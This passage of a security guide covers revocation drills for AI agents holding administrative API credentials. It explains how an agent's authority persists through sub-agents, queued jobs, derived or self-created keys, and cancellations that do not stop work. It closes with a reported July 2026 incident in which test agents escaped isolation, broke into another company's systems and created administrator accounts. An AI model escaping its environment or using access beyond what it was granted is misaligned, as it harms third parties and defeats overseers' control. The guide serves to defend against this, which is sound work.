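# Revocation drills for AI agents with administrative API credentials

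## What remains after an agent's chat session ends

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling software tools, together with the program that runs it. Some agents do administrative work at vendors, which are outside services such as cloud providers or software companies. This work includes inviting staff, issuing keys and changing permissions. It requires an administrative API credential, which is a key, token or role session that lets software manage an organisation's users, keys, permissions or settings. A revocation drill rehearses withdrawing the agent's authority at its vendors, with a set scenario, timings and pass criteria.

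Revocation drills are useful because closing an agent's chat session, the obvious way to stop it, withdraws none of its administrative authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that calls external services as a client application, subject to the usual authentication and authorization rules. A client's right to act depends on the credential it presents, and the vendor cannot tell whether anyone is still using the chat session.

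### The path of one administrative call

One small task for an agent is inviting a new colleague to a company's organisation on OpenAI's API Platform, the service through which developers use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the exchange between the model and the application, and OpenAI also publishes the code for sending such an invitation. Combining the two gives a call with five steps.

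1. The model proposes a tool call. Its output is a short structured message with the name of a tool and the arguments for it, here an email address and the role "reader". Nothing has changed anywhere yet.
2. The runtime, meaning the program around the model, carries out the proposal. It reads the Admin key from an environment variable (a named value that a program receives from the system it runs on), attaches the key to a request and sends it. The model does not need to see the key for this.
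3. The vendor checks the key, and whether the key has the permissions that the operation requires.
4. The vendor changes its stored state. An invitation now exists in the organisation's account, with its own identifier. Any such change, whether to a user, a key, a permission or a webhook (an address to which the vendor sends automatic notices), is a vendor-side change.
5. Both sides may record the event. The organisation that runs the agent keeps an action log of its tool calls, and the vendor keeps an audit log of administrative events in the customer's account. The runtime then returns the result to the model, which may propose another call.

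Only the first step, in which the model requests an action, needs a running model, and the model can keep running after the chat window closes. With OpenAI's models, ending the connection cancels an ordinary response. A response in background mode continues, but can be cancelled with a separate request. Even then, a tool call meant for the application has no effect until a program collects and executes it, which is the second step. An agent that looks stopped can therefore still act if a program somewhere still has the key and instructions to follow.

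Stopping that program is less certain than it looks. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) includes a test of one harness, or runtime, in which the testers pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. In all three trials, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command kept running and completed its side effect. The test covered only one harness in one mode, so it doesn't show how common the fault is, but it is reason enough not to accept a "stopped" message as proof.

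Steps 3 and 4, and the vendor's half of step 5, happen on the vendor's machines without involving the chat session. The call's effect also continues after the call ends. OpenAI's audit log has separate events for sending, accepting and deleting an invitation, and whoever controls the invited address may accept after the chat has closed.

### What an OpenAI Admin key permits

According to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*, the holder of an organisation Admin key can send and delete invitations, change users' roles, delete users, add and archive projects, and delete a project's API keys. The holder can also create service accounts (identities for programs) and further Admin keys. OpenAI's API reference, *Organization*, also covers groups, data retention settings, spend limits, rate limits and certificates. Whoever creates an Admin key chooses its permissions, so a particular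 key may allow only some of these actions.

An Admin key works only on the administration endpoints, so the agent cannot use it directly to generate text with a model. This restriction protects less than it seems to, because with the right permissions the agent can create a service account, give that account a role and issue it an ordinary API key that can call models. OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform* (Terraform is a tool that manages settings from configuration files) describes this sequence as normal onboarding. The API returns the full value of the new key only once, in its response. If the runtime passes that response back to the model unedited, the secret is now in the conversation, and quite possibly in the action log.

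An Admin key can also be used to create another Admin key. In OpenAI's example, this takes one request containing only a name for the new key. The second key has its own identifier and value, and somebody has to find it before they can delete it. OpenAI's *Admin API Keys* lists eight fields in a key's record: identifier, object type, name, owner, redacted value, and the times of creation, expiry and last use. None of them identifies the key used to make the request. The owner is always a user with the organisation's owner role, so the record of a key that an agent created carries a person's name.

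The audit log is the natural place left to look, but it may be empty because the customer gets audit log data only if an owner has turned on audit logging. OpenAI itself logs all authenticated requests to the Admin API for security and compliance.

### Carriers: what can still act

A carrier is anything through which the agent's authority can still act after the session ends. The term comes from Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, whose own list runs from child processes and timers to reservations and retry records. For an agent with administrative credentials, seven kinds cover most of the ground:

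- A background run. The agent's program is on a server, and goes on removing unused accounts after the user has shut the laptop.
- A sub-agent. The first agent started a second one and gave it part of the task. South warns that such chains of delegation lack clear mechanisms for narrowing the authority at each link.
- A queued or scheduled job. An entry in a queue tells another program to send a batch of invitations at six the next morning.
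- A copied credential. The agent wrote the Admin key into a configuration file so that a script could use it.
- A derived token. The agent used one temporary credential to obtain another.
- A credential the agent created, such as the second Admin key above.
- An operation the vendor has already accepted. The agent asked for a bulk deletion, and the vendor is still working through it.

The last kind is awkward because no action on the credential affects it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. Revocation blocks a retry but does not show whether the service completed the original request, so someone has to check the service or ask the vendor.

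Expiry dates do not reliably end an agent's access either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the lifetime of a token from the lifetime of a task, since a token may still be valid when the task is over. South notes that a long task can also outlive its first access token, which is why programs for such tasks need a way to refresh their tokens. An agent with a short-lived token may therefore well be able to get another when it expires.

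Access can last longer when a program uses one temporary token to get another. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, lets a program take on a role, a named set of permissions, for a limited time. By default, a role session lasts one hour, according to AWS's *AssumeRole*. A program can use one role session to take on a second role, which AWS calls role chaining, and a chained session can last at most an hour. The cap applies to each session separately, so a second session that begins in minute 55 of the first could run until minute 115.

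Zhu and Wang also tested where a withdrawal has to take effect. They took a worker process that had already scheduled an action, told it to cancel, waited for it to acknowledge, and then let it present the action anyway. With cancellation alone, the receiving end accepted the late action in both cases. It also accepted the action when the testers had stopped the source from issuing new authority. It rejected the identical action only when it had its own block against the old authority, in two cases out of two. The tests ran locally with inert records and no real vendor, so they don't show how OpenAI or AWS would behave, but the logic that the receiving end has to refuse the request still applies.

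### Suspending, revoking, rotating and deleting

Four remedies are easy to confuse, and they leave different things behind.

Suspending a credential or identity blocks it in a way that someone can undo, while revoking a credential or permission withdraws it for good. Which of these is possible depends on the issuer, the system that creates a credential and can declare it invalid. OpenAI's API has four operations for Admin keys (create, list, retrieve and delete), so an administrator can delete a key through the API but not pause it. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* describes the credentials for a role session as valid until they expire and impossible to revoke. But AWS evaluates their permissions at every request, so removing the permissions has the same effect as revoking the credentials. An administrator can add a rule that denies everything and remove it later, which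 makes the rule a suspension for as long as the session lasts. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, such a change may take a few minutes to take effect. This interval between a revocation at the issuer and its enforcement everywhere is called the propagation delay.

Rotating a credential means issuing a new one, moving its users to it and invalidating the old one. For service accounts, OpenAI's procedure is to create a new account and key, deploy the key, check that the application works, and then delete the old account. This keeps the application running, but the old key also works until the last step. Rotation is therefore fine for routine maintenance but can't replace a block when an agent has to stop immediately.

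Deleting the agent's identity, which sounds like the most thorough of the four, can remove less than people expect. If the agent acts through a service account, deleting that account doesn't affect any Admin key the agent holds, because an Admin key belongs to a human owner. Projects, invitations and other accounts that the agent set up also remain, since they are separate records, each with its own delete or archive operation. Another application may depend on the same service account, and OpenAI asks for explicit review before a deletion, especially while the old credential still serves traffic.

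### Five conditions for complete revocation

A withdrawal is complete when all of the following hold.

1. No run can act. A run is one execution of an agent on a task, including the work it starts in the background, so this condition extends to sub-agents and queued jobs.
2. No vendor accepts the agent's credentials, or any credential that the agent derived or created with them. The time to establish is that of the last accepted request, the latest request under the withdrawn authority that a vendor carried out.
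3. The organisation has replaced every exposed credential. A credential counts as exposed if the agent could read it, whether or not there is any sign that it did.
4. The records are complete. The action log and the audit logs cover the whole period in which the agent could act, up to the last accepted request.
5. Someone can explain every vendor-side change. This needs a baseline, a saved copy of the vendor's configuration from before the run, to compare with the present state.

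After the second condition is met, the agent can do nothing more, but people it gave access to may still have it. If the agent invited an outside address as an organisation owner and the invitee accepted, the new owner can still sign in normally even though none of the keys work. Only checking the fifth condition would reveal this. That condition requires changes to be explained rather than reversed because some can't be reversed. For example, OpenAI warns that data deleted through the Admin API is not recoverable.

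Sometimes a drill can't determine whether a condition is met, for instance when a vendor provides no way to list pending operations. Zhu and Wang's protocol gives such cases a separate verdict, "indeterminate", which neither a timeout nor the agent's assurance that it has stopped can change to a pass. The same rule is appropriate for all five conditions.

### A constructed example

In a hypothetical case, a company's operations agent maintains staff accounts and access settings. At 10:00 the agent obtains an AWS role session that lasts the default one hour. At 10:20 its operator decides to withdraw the agent's authority and closes the chat.

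| What the agent has or left behind | Its position at 10:20 in the constructed example |
|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation Admin key, in the runtime's environment | Works until it expires or someone deletes it |
| AWS role session | Valid until 11:00 |
| Google API key, in the same environment | Belongs to another tool; the agent had no need of it but could read it |
| One sub-agent | Still reviewing AWS permissions with the role session |
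| One job in a queue | Due at 11:30, to send three invitations with the Admin key |

The program that runs the job reads the Admin key from an environment variable when the job starts. If the company deletes the old key and puts a replacement in the same variable, the job will still run at 11:30, using the new key. The second condition would then hold for the old key, but the first would fail.

Waiting is no better. The role session expires at 11:00, but if the sub-agent has used it to assume another role, a session started at 10:55 could last until 11:55. The three invitations go out at 11:30. The Google key remains in the environment, and nobody has yet reviewed what the agent changed before 10:20.

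## Preparing the inventory, the right to revoke and the baseline

Before an incident, the company needs an inventory of the credentials the agent can use, responders with the right to cancel each one, and a baseline of the vendors' settings from before the run. In the constructed example, the operator decides at 10:20 to withdraw the agent's authority. If responders have to gather this information then, the agent can keep working while they look. Some of it may be impossible to find out later, such as the role a user had before the agent changed it.

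### What the inventory should record

The inventory works best with one entry per credential, since credentials are what an issuer revokes. It should cover every credential the agent can read, including any that belong to other tools. Each entry needs eight fields:

1. The agent that uses the credential, and the person responsible for that agent.
2. The credential's identifier and its issuer. The secret itself stays out, otherwise the inventory is one more copy to protect.
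3. The effective permissions, meaning everything the holder can do in practice, including through other credentials it can create.
4. The person or program that created the credential.
5. The expiry date.
6. Every place that holds a copy, such as a secret manager (a protected store for passwords and keys), an environment variable or a configuration file.
7. Other systems that use the credential.
8. The people who can revoke it, including a deputy.

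"Responsible" in the first field can mean two things. Microsoft separates them in Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities in the Entra sign-in service. An owner manages the agent technically, while a sponsor answers for its purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. Every agent identity must have a sponsor, but an owner is optional. Either can disable the agent. One passage in Microsoft's description reserves the right to re-enable it for owners, but another lists this among the sponsor's rights. A company that plans to suspend an agent and restore it later should test beforehand who can re-enable it.

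Effective permissions are probably the hardest field to fill in. In the video for Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials*, Roy Katmor, chief executive of the software company Orchid, describes an onboarding agent that works with HR, payroll, ticketing and an identity provider. Its account ends up with permissions well beyond what its original job required. He recommends comparing what the company approved with what the agent does.

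The vendor's list of keys may not show what each key is permitted to do. The record that OpenAI's API returns for an Admin key has no field for permissions, so whoever creates the key should write them down at the time. For ordinary API keys, OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* lists full permissions as the default, and the dialog for creating a service account's key doesn't show the permission controls.

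An agent's access can also grow without a new credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this tool-set drift and gives the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email or payments. The paper recommends a fresh approval whenever an agent gets a new tool. It also recommends recording whether the agent may create sub-agents, and with that record responders know whether to look for them.

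The seventh field should include systems that depend on the agent's work, even if they never use its credential. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an article by someone at a compliance software company, describes an imaginary agent that keeps a customer record current and a renewal system that reads the record every Monday. After someone deletes the agent, the renewal system keeps sending quotes based on a record that nobody has updated for weeks. This kind of dependency is easy to miss because no list of keys would contain it.

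### The inventory for the constructed example

The table below fills in the eight fields for the constructed example. The job titles and the room-booking tool are also constructed.

| Field | OpenAI organisation Admin key | AWS role session | Google API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or tool, and responsible person | Operations agent; IT manager | Operations agent; IT manager | Room-booking tool; facilities manager |
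| Issuer | OpenAI API Platform | AWS | Google |
| Effective permissions | Invite and remove users, manage projects, create service accounts and more Admin keys | Change staff access settings | Not recorded |
| Creator | IT manager | The agent's runtime, at 10:00 | A contractor who has left |
| Expiry | None | 11:00 | Not recorded |
| Copies | Secret manager; runtime's environment | Runtime; sub-agent | Booking tool's server; runtime's environment |
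| Other users | Job queue; weekly spending report | Sub-agent | Room-booking tool |
| Who can revoke | IT manager (on leave) or security lead, both organisation owners | AWS administrator on call, by removing the role's permissions | Not recorded |

An inventory that someone updates once a month can't include a session that lasts one hour, so for AWS the company lists the role in advance, and everyone and everything allowed to assume it. The responder then adds the start and end of the current session from the action log.

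The Google column has three gaps, which is typical of a key that reached the agent's environment by accident. An inventory based on what the company meant to give the agent would omit this key, so someone has to list everything in the runtime's environment to find it. "Not recorded" is an acceptable entry for a day or two, but the company should fill the gaps before a drill or an incident.

At 10:20, the operator can also see from the table that the security lead can delete the OpenAI key while the IT manager is away, and that deleting it will stop the weekly spending report.

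### Who can revoke an OpenAI Admin key

A responder may find the correct key but lack the right to revoke it. The rules in OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* are an example. They apply to keys for a ChatGPT workspace, which is the managed ChatGPT account of a company, school or healthcare organisation. Depending on its permissions, a key can be used to manage the workspace's users, groups, invitations and usage limits.

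| Responder's role | Keys the responder created | Keys someone else created |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace owner | Can revoke | Can revoke |
| Workspace admin | Can revoke if the key's permissions are available to the admin's current role | Cannot revoke |
| Global admin or API Platform organisation owner, with no owner or admin role in the workspace | Cannot revoke | Cannot revoke |

In a hypothetical case, a workspace admin on night duty notices unexpected invitations and traces them to a key that another admin created. The admin on duty has the same role as the key's creator but can't revoke the key, and has to reach either the creator or a workspace owner. If the company's only owner is on a plane, the key keeps working until the admin can reach one of them.

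Admins can also lose control of their own keys. If a workspace owner creates a key with owner-only permissions and later becomes an admin, their new role doesn't include those permissions, so an owner has to revoke the key. According to OpenAI, a key can stop working when its creator loses the required access or when someone deactivates the creator's account. The key might therefore stop working before anyone revokes it, but a responder shouldn't count on that. Removing a departing employee may also break an integration that nobody had connected with that person.

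A key that a workspace owner creates can default to all permissions and no expiry date. The other expiry options are 30, 60 or 90 days, or a custom period of 1 to 365 days. An owner can reduce the permissions later, but nobody can change the expiry after the key is created. To give a permanent key an end date, the company has to issue a new key, move the integration to it and revoke the old one. A responder also can't end access more gently by bringing the expiry date forward.

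OpenAI manages Admin keys for the API Platform separately, and only organisation owners can create them. The key in the constructed example is an Admin key. A role in the ChatGPT workspace doesn't by itself give anyone control over it, so a company that uses both products needs separate inventory entries for them and must check the responders' roles in both.

### One credential per agent or a shared one

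Sharing a credential saves work. If five automations use the same vendor, one shared key means one secret to store, rotate and inventory instead of five. But in an emergency, revoking that key to stop one automation also stops the other four. This may well make a responder hesitate, and a responder who doesn't know the key is shared will cause an outage.

A shared key also needs the combined permissions of everything that uses it, so each automation can do whatever any of the others can. Astrix Security's *OWASP NHI Top 10*, a commentary on a list of risks with programs' accounts and keys, gives the example of two services that share an API key, where an attacker who breaches one service gains access to both. Revoking only one agent's part of a shared key is impossible. The Help Net Security article on retired agents describes an agent that shares a token with two other automations, so nobody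 can tell which permissions belong to the agent and which to the systems still running.

Sharing one key among several agents also makes investigation harder. The vendor may see only that key, and *Authorization Architectures* warns that it can then become impossible to tell which agent took an action.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. OpenAI also advises using separate keys for different integrations or workflows. Separate credentials make sense for any agent that can change users, keys or permissions. Sharing a key is easier to defend if it can only read harmless data, because the worst result of revoking it in an emergency is a few missing reports.

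Separate keys have limits. If an agent can read an environment that holds five keys, all five are exposed, as with the Google key in the constructed example. Even when an agent has a separate key, the responder still has to search for any other keys the agent created with it.

*Authorization Architectures* warns that heavy registration procedures push people to create agents without registering them. A short form that issues the agent's own key at the end is probably better than a long one that staff avoid by borrowing a colleague's key.

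### Access for responders

Responders shouldn't use the agent's own credential, even though an Admin key with the right permissions can delete other Admin keys. Their requests would be difficult to tell apart from the agent's afterwards, because both would use the same key. Deleting that key would also end the responders' access, possibly before they had found a second key that the agent created.

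It is better for at least two people to have the necessary role at each vendor, under their own names. GitHub's *Maintaining ownership continuity for your organization* recommends two owners because a sole owner may be unreachable. Even two may not be enough, because an agent that can manage users might have removed or demoted the responders' accounts, or changed the identity provider they use to sign in.

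Emergency access accounts cover such cases. The Australian Signals Directorate's configuration guide *Enterprise users* calls them a last resort, for instance when an attacker has compromised all the privileged administrator accounts. Microsoft describes less dramatic ways to get locked out of Entra. An organization's identity provider may fail, the last person with top-level access may leave, or every administrator may need approval to use their role when no active approver remains.

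Microsoft recommends two or more emergency accounts, with these properties:

- They belong to no individual employee, and several members of the administration team can reach the credentials, which should be in separate fireproof safes.
- They don't depend on the company's usual identity provider, and they use a different sign-in method from ordinary administrator accounts.
- Their top-level role is permanently active, so using it requires no approval.
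- Every sign-in alerts the other administrators.

The first property makes it harder to tell who used the account, because the account is shared. Microsoft accepts individual emergency accounts as an alternative that gives better accountability. Its instructions are for Entra, but it says most organisations also need emergency access to other critical systems, including outside software services that use the company's sign-in. Whatever the arrangement, the credentials must never be in an environment that an agent can read.

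Emergency access accounts also need regular testing. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that a company may otherwise discover in a crisis that the credentials have expired, someone has disabled the accounts or the alerts don't work. Microsoft recommends testing them at least every 90 days and after changes in IT staff. The test should include an administrative task as well as signing in. For an agent drill, a suitable task is revoking a harmless test key at each vendor, which checks that the account has the right the responder will need.

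### Saving the baseline

A baseline is most useful for changes that are hard to see afterwards. Deleted objects sometimes go to a recycle bin, but Microsoft's *Recoverability Overview* (2026) points out that a misconfiguration changes an object in place. If an agent changes a user's role from reader to owner, the user is still there and looks normal, so someone needs a saved copy to see that the role has changed.

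For each vendor, the company should save at least the following:

| Objects | Details to save |
|---|---|
| Users and invitations | Identifier, email address, role, and whether an invitation is pending |
| Roles and groups | Permissions and members |
| Keys and service accounts | Identifier, name, owner, permissions, creation and expiry times; never the full secret |
| Webhooks | Destination address, the events that trigger a notice, and whether the webhook is active |
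| App grants (permissions for an outside application to act in the account) | The application, its permissions and who approved it |

A script can collect much of this. OpenAI's Admin API can list the organisation's users, invitations, projects and Admin keys, along with each project's members, service accounts and API keys. The script should have its own read-only key, so revoking the agent's key doesn't stop the exports. If a vendor offers no way to export a setting, someone can copy it by hand or record that the baseline leaves it out. An organisation owner should turn on audit logging at this stage, because a baseline doesn't show who made a change.

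Microsoft's *Recoverability best practices* recommends saving these records regularly in an external repository that keeps every version. The agent must not have write access to this repository. Otherwise it could change the baseline along with the settings, and a comparison would find no difference.

A vendor's automatic backup helps but may not be enough. Microsoft (2026) describes a preview feature that backs up Entra once a day and keeps each backup for up to five days. If an agent changes a role on Monday and nobody notices until the following Monday, every surviving backup already contains the change. Microsoft also says the feature can't re-create permanently deleted objects. The company should therefore keep its own copies for at least as long as its longest agent run, plus the time it might take to notice a problem.

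How often to save a baseline depends mostly on how many other people change the settings. In the constructed example, the company saves one every night at 02:00. By the time the agent runs at 10:00, eight hours of ordinary staff changes could be mixed with the agent's. A second export at 09:50 reduces that period to ten minutes. The nightly copy is still useful for runs that nobody announced. An agent that runs continuously has no clear starting point, so the company needs a series of copies from which to choose the last one made before the trouble began.

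Exports take time. If the script reads the users at 09:50 and the keys at 09:53, an object that someone changed in between may appear in its old state in one list and its new state in the other. Saving the export's start and finish times lets a reviewer recognise such cases.

### How outdated records show themselves

The best way to check the inventory is to compare it with each vendor's current list of credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly recommend regularly comparing the register of agents with the agents that are actually running. They also recommend denying access to any agent or key that isn't in the register. A company can enforce that on its own systems, but an outside vendor doesn't consult a customer's register, so the company has to rely on the comparison to find unregistered keys there.

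Several kinds of mismatch are worth investigating:

- The vendor lists a key that the inventory doesn't. An employee may have created it without registering it, or an agent may have.
- The inventory lists a key that the vendor doesn't. Someone has probably deleted it, and a replacement may exist somewhere.
- The vendor's "last used" time is later than the date on which the company retired the agent. The Help Net Security article warns that an agent can disappear from the inventory months before its credentials lose their permissions.
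- The responsible person, or the only person who can revoke the key, has left or changed roles.

This comparison can't find keys at an overlooked vendor, and a vendor's list doesn't show where copies of a key are stored. Searching the company's servers and configuration files can find some of those copies.

For the baseline, the company can make a fresh export while no agent is running and compare it with the previous one. Staff should be able to explain every difference. If they can't, either the previous export is too old to separate an agent's changes from everyone else's, or someone is making changes outside the normal process. Finding no differences in a busy account is also suspicious, because the export may have failed and left the old file in place. To test this, staff can add a harmless user with no permissions and check that it appears in the next export. If the user is missing,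 the export script may have lost its access or be reading only the first page of a long list.

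## Stopping runs, delegated tasks and queued work

An agent's work may extend to sub-agents, tool servers and queues by the time someone decides to withdraw its authority. The credential inventory doesn't list this work, so responders need a second record of what each run has started. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends recording delegated and scheduled work, and the permissions it uses, where the agent can't change the record. Lu reports no experiment and addresses only agents under test, but administrative agents leave the same kinds of work behind.

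### The stopping procedure

1. Block new runs. Turn off everything that can start the agent, including schedules, webhooks and any program that restarts it after a crash. Also look for work that begins because the agent stops. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Someone has to disable that task before stopping the agent.
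2. Cancel the current runs. If it takes only seconds, first copy each run's log and its list of open tasks.
3. Stop the sub-agents. Each one needs its own cancellation. The parent goes first because it might otherwise replace a sub-agent that disappears.
4. Freeze the queues and schedules. Freezing is safer than emptying, because the waiting jobs are evidence and some may belong to other systems. A frozen queue hands out no new jobs, but a worker program may already have taken one. Failed jobs may also be due for another attempt.
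5. Confirm at the process. Check the operating system's list of running programs, or the equivalent list on a cloud platform, on every machine where the agent or its workers ran. The agent's own status page isn't enough.
6. Confirm at the vendor. Look for requests that arrived after the stop, and for operations that the vendor has accepted but not finished.

If responders cancel a run before they block new ones, a schedule can start it again while they are dealing with the sub-agents. Once they have blocked new runs, several people can work on steps 2 to 4 in parallel.

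Responders can easily miss saved instructions, such as a note the agent left in shared memory for the next run to finish the task. Lu recommends disabling any such instructions before a restart. Responders may also have to freeze a whole queue, including other teams' work, if records are too incomplete to show which jobs belong to the agent.

For the last two steps, Lu recommends a verifier that is separate from the software doing the stopping. The verifier's job is much simpler than the agent's, because it can check whether a process is still running without understanding a plan. In an emergency, this check should come after the shutdown so that it doesn't cause a delay.

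### Why cancellation is often only a request

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Under the protocol, a program should cancel a request and stop waiting if it gets no answer in time (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Over a web connection, closing the response stream counts as cancellation. Cancelling frees the waiting program, but the tool server may already have sent an invitation or deletion request to the vendor.

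A server can handle longer work as a task. It replies at once with a task ID, and the agent's program asks for the result later. Under *Tasks*, an extension to the Model Context Protocol, cancelling a task takes a separate request. The server must acknowledge that request but doesn't have to stop the work. After the acknowledgement, the task may still have the status "working" and may end as "completed".

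The server decides whether to create a task for each request, so a stop button that only closes connections would not stop work that has become a task.

Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, compares the July 2026 revision with the November 2025 version. In the older version, the reply to a cancellation included the task's state. The reply now only acknowledges the cancellation request, so a responder has to ask for the status separately. The new revision also removes the operation for listing tasks, so nobody can use the standard to ask a server which tasks it is still running for the agent.

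The task IDs therefore have to come from the company's own records. The extension recommends saving them in durable storage, but it also allows a program to delete everything it holds about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. That is fine when a user no longer wants a report, but a responder needs the IDs until the work is confirmed to have ended, so the agent's program should keep them until then.

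Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for passing tasks between agents, possibly at different companies. Version 1.0 has operations for listing and cancelling tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. But Zhu and Wang point out that A2A defines cancellation as an attempt, with no guarantee that all the underlying work has ended. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, developers should expect no more updates on a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. An absence of updates is weak evidence that the work has stopped, because the agent could still be working without sending them.

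The responder may also be unable to see the receiving agent's own sub-tasks. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a principle of opaque execution, under which agents can work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. If the company's agent passed a task to another firm's agent, the responder may have to telephone that firm.

Zhu and Wang consider cooperative cancellation necessary because remote work may already be irreversible. An acknowledgement shows only that the cancellation arrived, so the responder still has to check whether the work stopped.

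### What agent frameworks do after a cancellation

Cancellation can also fail inside the company's own software. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this in six open-source frameworks for building agents.

Khan wrote very small workflows from ordinary program functions, without a language model. Each "tool" wrote one entry to a log when a real tool would send its email or change its record. He defined failure in advance as an entry that appears after the caller learns that the run has been cancelled or has timed out. Leaving out the model removed a source of randomness, so any late entry came from the framework or the programming language beneath it.

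| Framework | Late effect after cancellation | Late effect after a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes for blocking tools, no for asynchronous ones | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes for blocking tools; no result for asynchronous ones | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes for blocking tools, no for asynchronous ones | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes for blocking tools, no for asynchronous ones | No for asynchronous tools; the framework refuses to set its own timeout on a blocking tool |
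| CrewAI | Yes for blocking tools; no result for asynchronous ones | The error came only after the work had finished and taken effect |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes, even for asynchronous tools | Yes |

In all six frameworks, a tool could still take effect after cancellation in at least one setup. In Python, the result depended on how the developer had written the tool. An asynchronous tool regularly hands control back to the main program, which can then end it, but a blocking tool runs in a separate thread that the framework can't interrupt. An operator who presses "cancel" can't see which kind is running.

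The deadline results varied more. The versions of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework that Khan tested have no built-in run timeout, so he set a deadline from outside. OpenAI's framework rejects a timeout on any tool that the timeout couldn't stop, which is inconvenient for developers but at least doesn't give anyone false confidence.

Khan ran similar tests on Temporal, a system that runs long jobs and records every step. A blocking job that never reported back to Temporal still took effect after its cancellation. The same job stopped in time when it sent regular signals, because Temporal delivers cancellations in reply to them. Temporal documents this behaviour, so developers can plan for it.

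These tests show that late effects happen but don't measure how often they happen in practice. Khan also puts the damage at one unfinished effect per cancelled run, but if the tool is a script that changes the roles of 300 users, a single call can change many of them after the operator has cancelled it. Tools that make one change per call and check for a stop order between calls are easier to stop. For other tools, the responder should wait at least as long as the slowest one can take before checking the vendor's records.

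Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that must approve every effect and rejects requests from cancelled runs. It blocked the failures in all six frameworks, provided no effect could bypass it. A company could apply the same idea to an administrative agent by keeping the Admin key in a gateway that adds it to approved requests. Closing the gateway would then stop the run, its sub-agents and its queued jobs together. This wouldn't help in the constructed example, because the key is also in the runtime's environment.

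### Whether to stop the run or cut its credentials first

Revoking the credentials first is usually faster. Deleting a credential once at the issuer affects the main run, the sub-agents, the queued jobs and any copies that nobody has found, as long as they use the same credential. It also works when the agent's program ignores a cancellation.

The main problem with revoking a key during a run is that it can leave operations half-finished. For example, an agent may move an employee between groups by removing them from the old group and then adding them to the new one. If the key stops working between the two requests, the employee has no access. A worse case is when the agent has created a service account with a broad role and the key stops working before it can narrow that role.

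A run that is still active may also react to the refusals by repeating the request or trying another key it can read, such as the Google key in the constructed example.

Stopping the run before revoking the agent's credential gives the run a chance to finish its current operation and save its records. Responders can then see what it was doing and which tasks it had open, and they can still use the credential if they need it to query or cancel those tasks. But until they revoke the credential, the agent could use it to create another.

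Operators can lose evidence whether they revoke the key or stop the program first. If the program crashes because its key has failed, it may lose the unsaved part of the conversation and its list of sub-agents. Killing the program abruptly loses the same things.

Cutting an agent's administrative credentials before stopping its run is the better default when the agent is making harmful changes or nobody can explain what it is doing. An administrator can repair a missing group membership in a minute, but may not be able to restore a deleted project. Stopping the run first suits planned work, such as retiring an agent. For cases in between, the company can set a time limit in advance, such as two minutes to stop the run, after which someone cuts the credentials whether or not it has stopped. If two responders are available, one can stop the run while the other cuts the credentials.

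### OpenAI's response to its July 2026 incident

Neither action is enough if responders miss some of the agent's work or restart it too soon. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

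| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders trace suspicious network activity to a test run. On-call staff advise that stopping the run isn't required. |
| 5 July | Responders find an unauthorised user and other changes in an internal software service. OpenAI takes the service offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again. |
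| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 19 July | An alert arrives at 12:03. Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI removes 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and blocks the test from starting again. |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the main model family involved has shut down. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more saved version of the model, which it had found in the meantime. |

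The timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), compiled from a conference talk by OpenAI, lists the first revocation under 4 July. OpenAI's report dates the outage that led to it to late on 4 July and the revocation itself to 5 July. According to Willison, OpenAI began revoking affected credentials again on 19 July.

Two days after the first revocation, OpenAI restarted the same type of test, having closed the weaknesses it knew about. The first revocation therefore doesn't show the effect of cutting credentials alone. Within a day of the restart, agents were again active outside their permitted environment. During the first response, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't know how significant the communication between agents was. Responders should therefore keep new runs blocked until they can explain how the agent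 got the access they have just removed.

On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. An agent created an administrator account 49 minutes before that attempt, and responders deleted the account about eight hours after it was created. Some of the delay was spent working out what the alert meant. A rule letting on-call staff pause a run while they investigate would have made the delay less harmful, and might also have changed the decision of 27 June. OpenAI now plans to define who can pause or end such activity.

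The discovery before 29 July shows a risk in step 5. Staff had reported shutting down everything they knew about, but their report left out one low-traffic version of the model.

### Deciding whether everything has stopped

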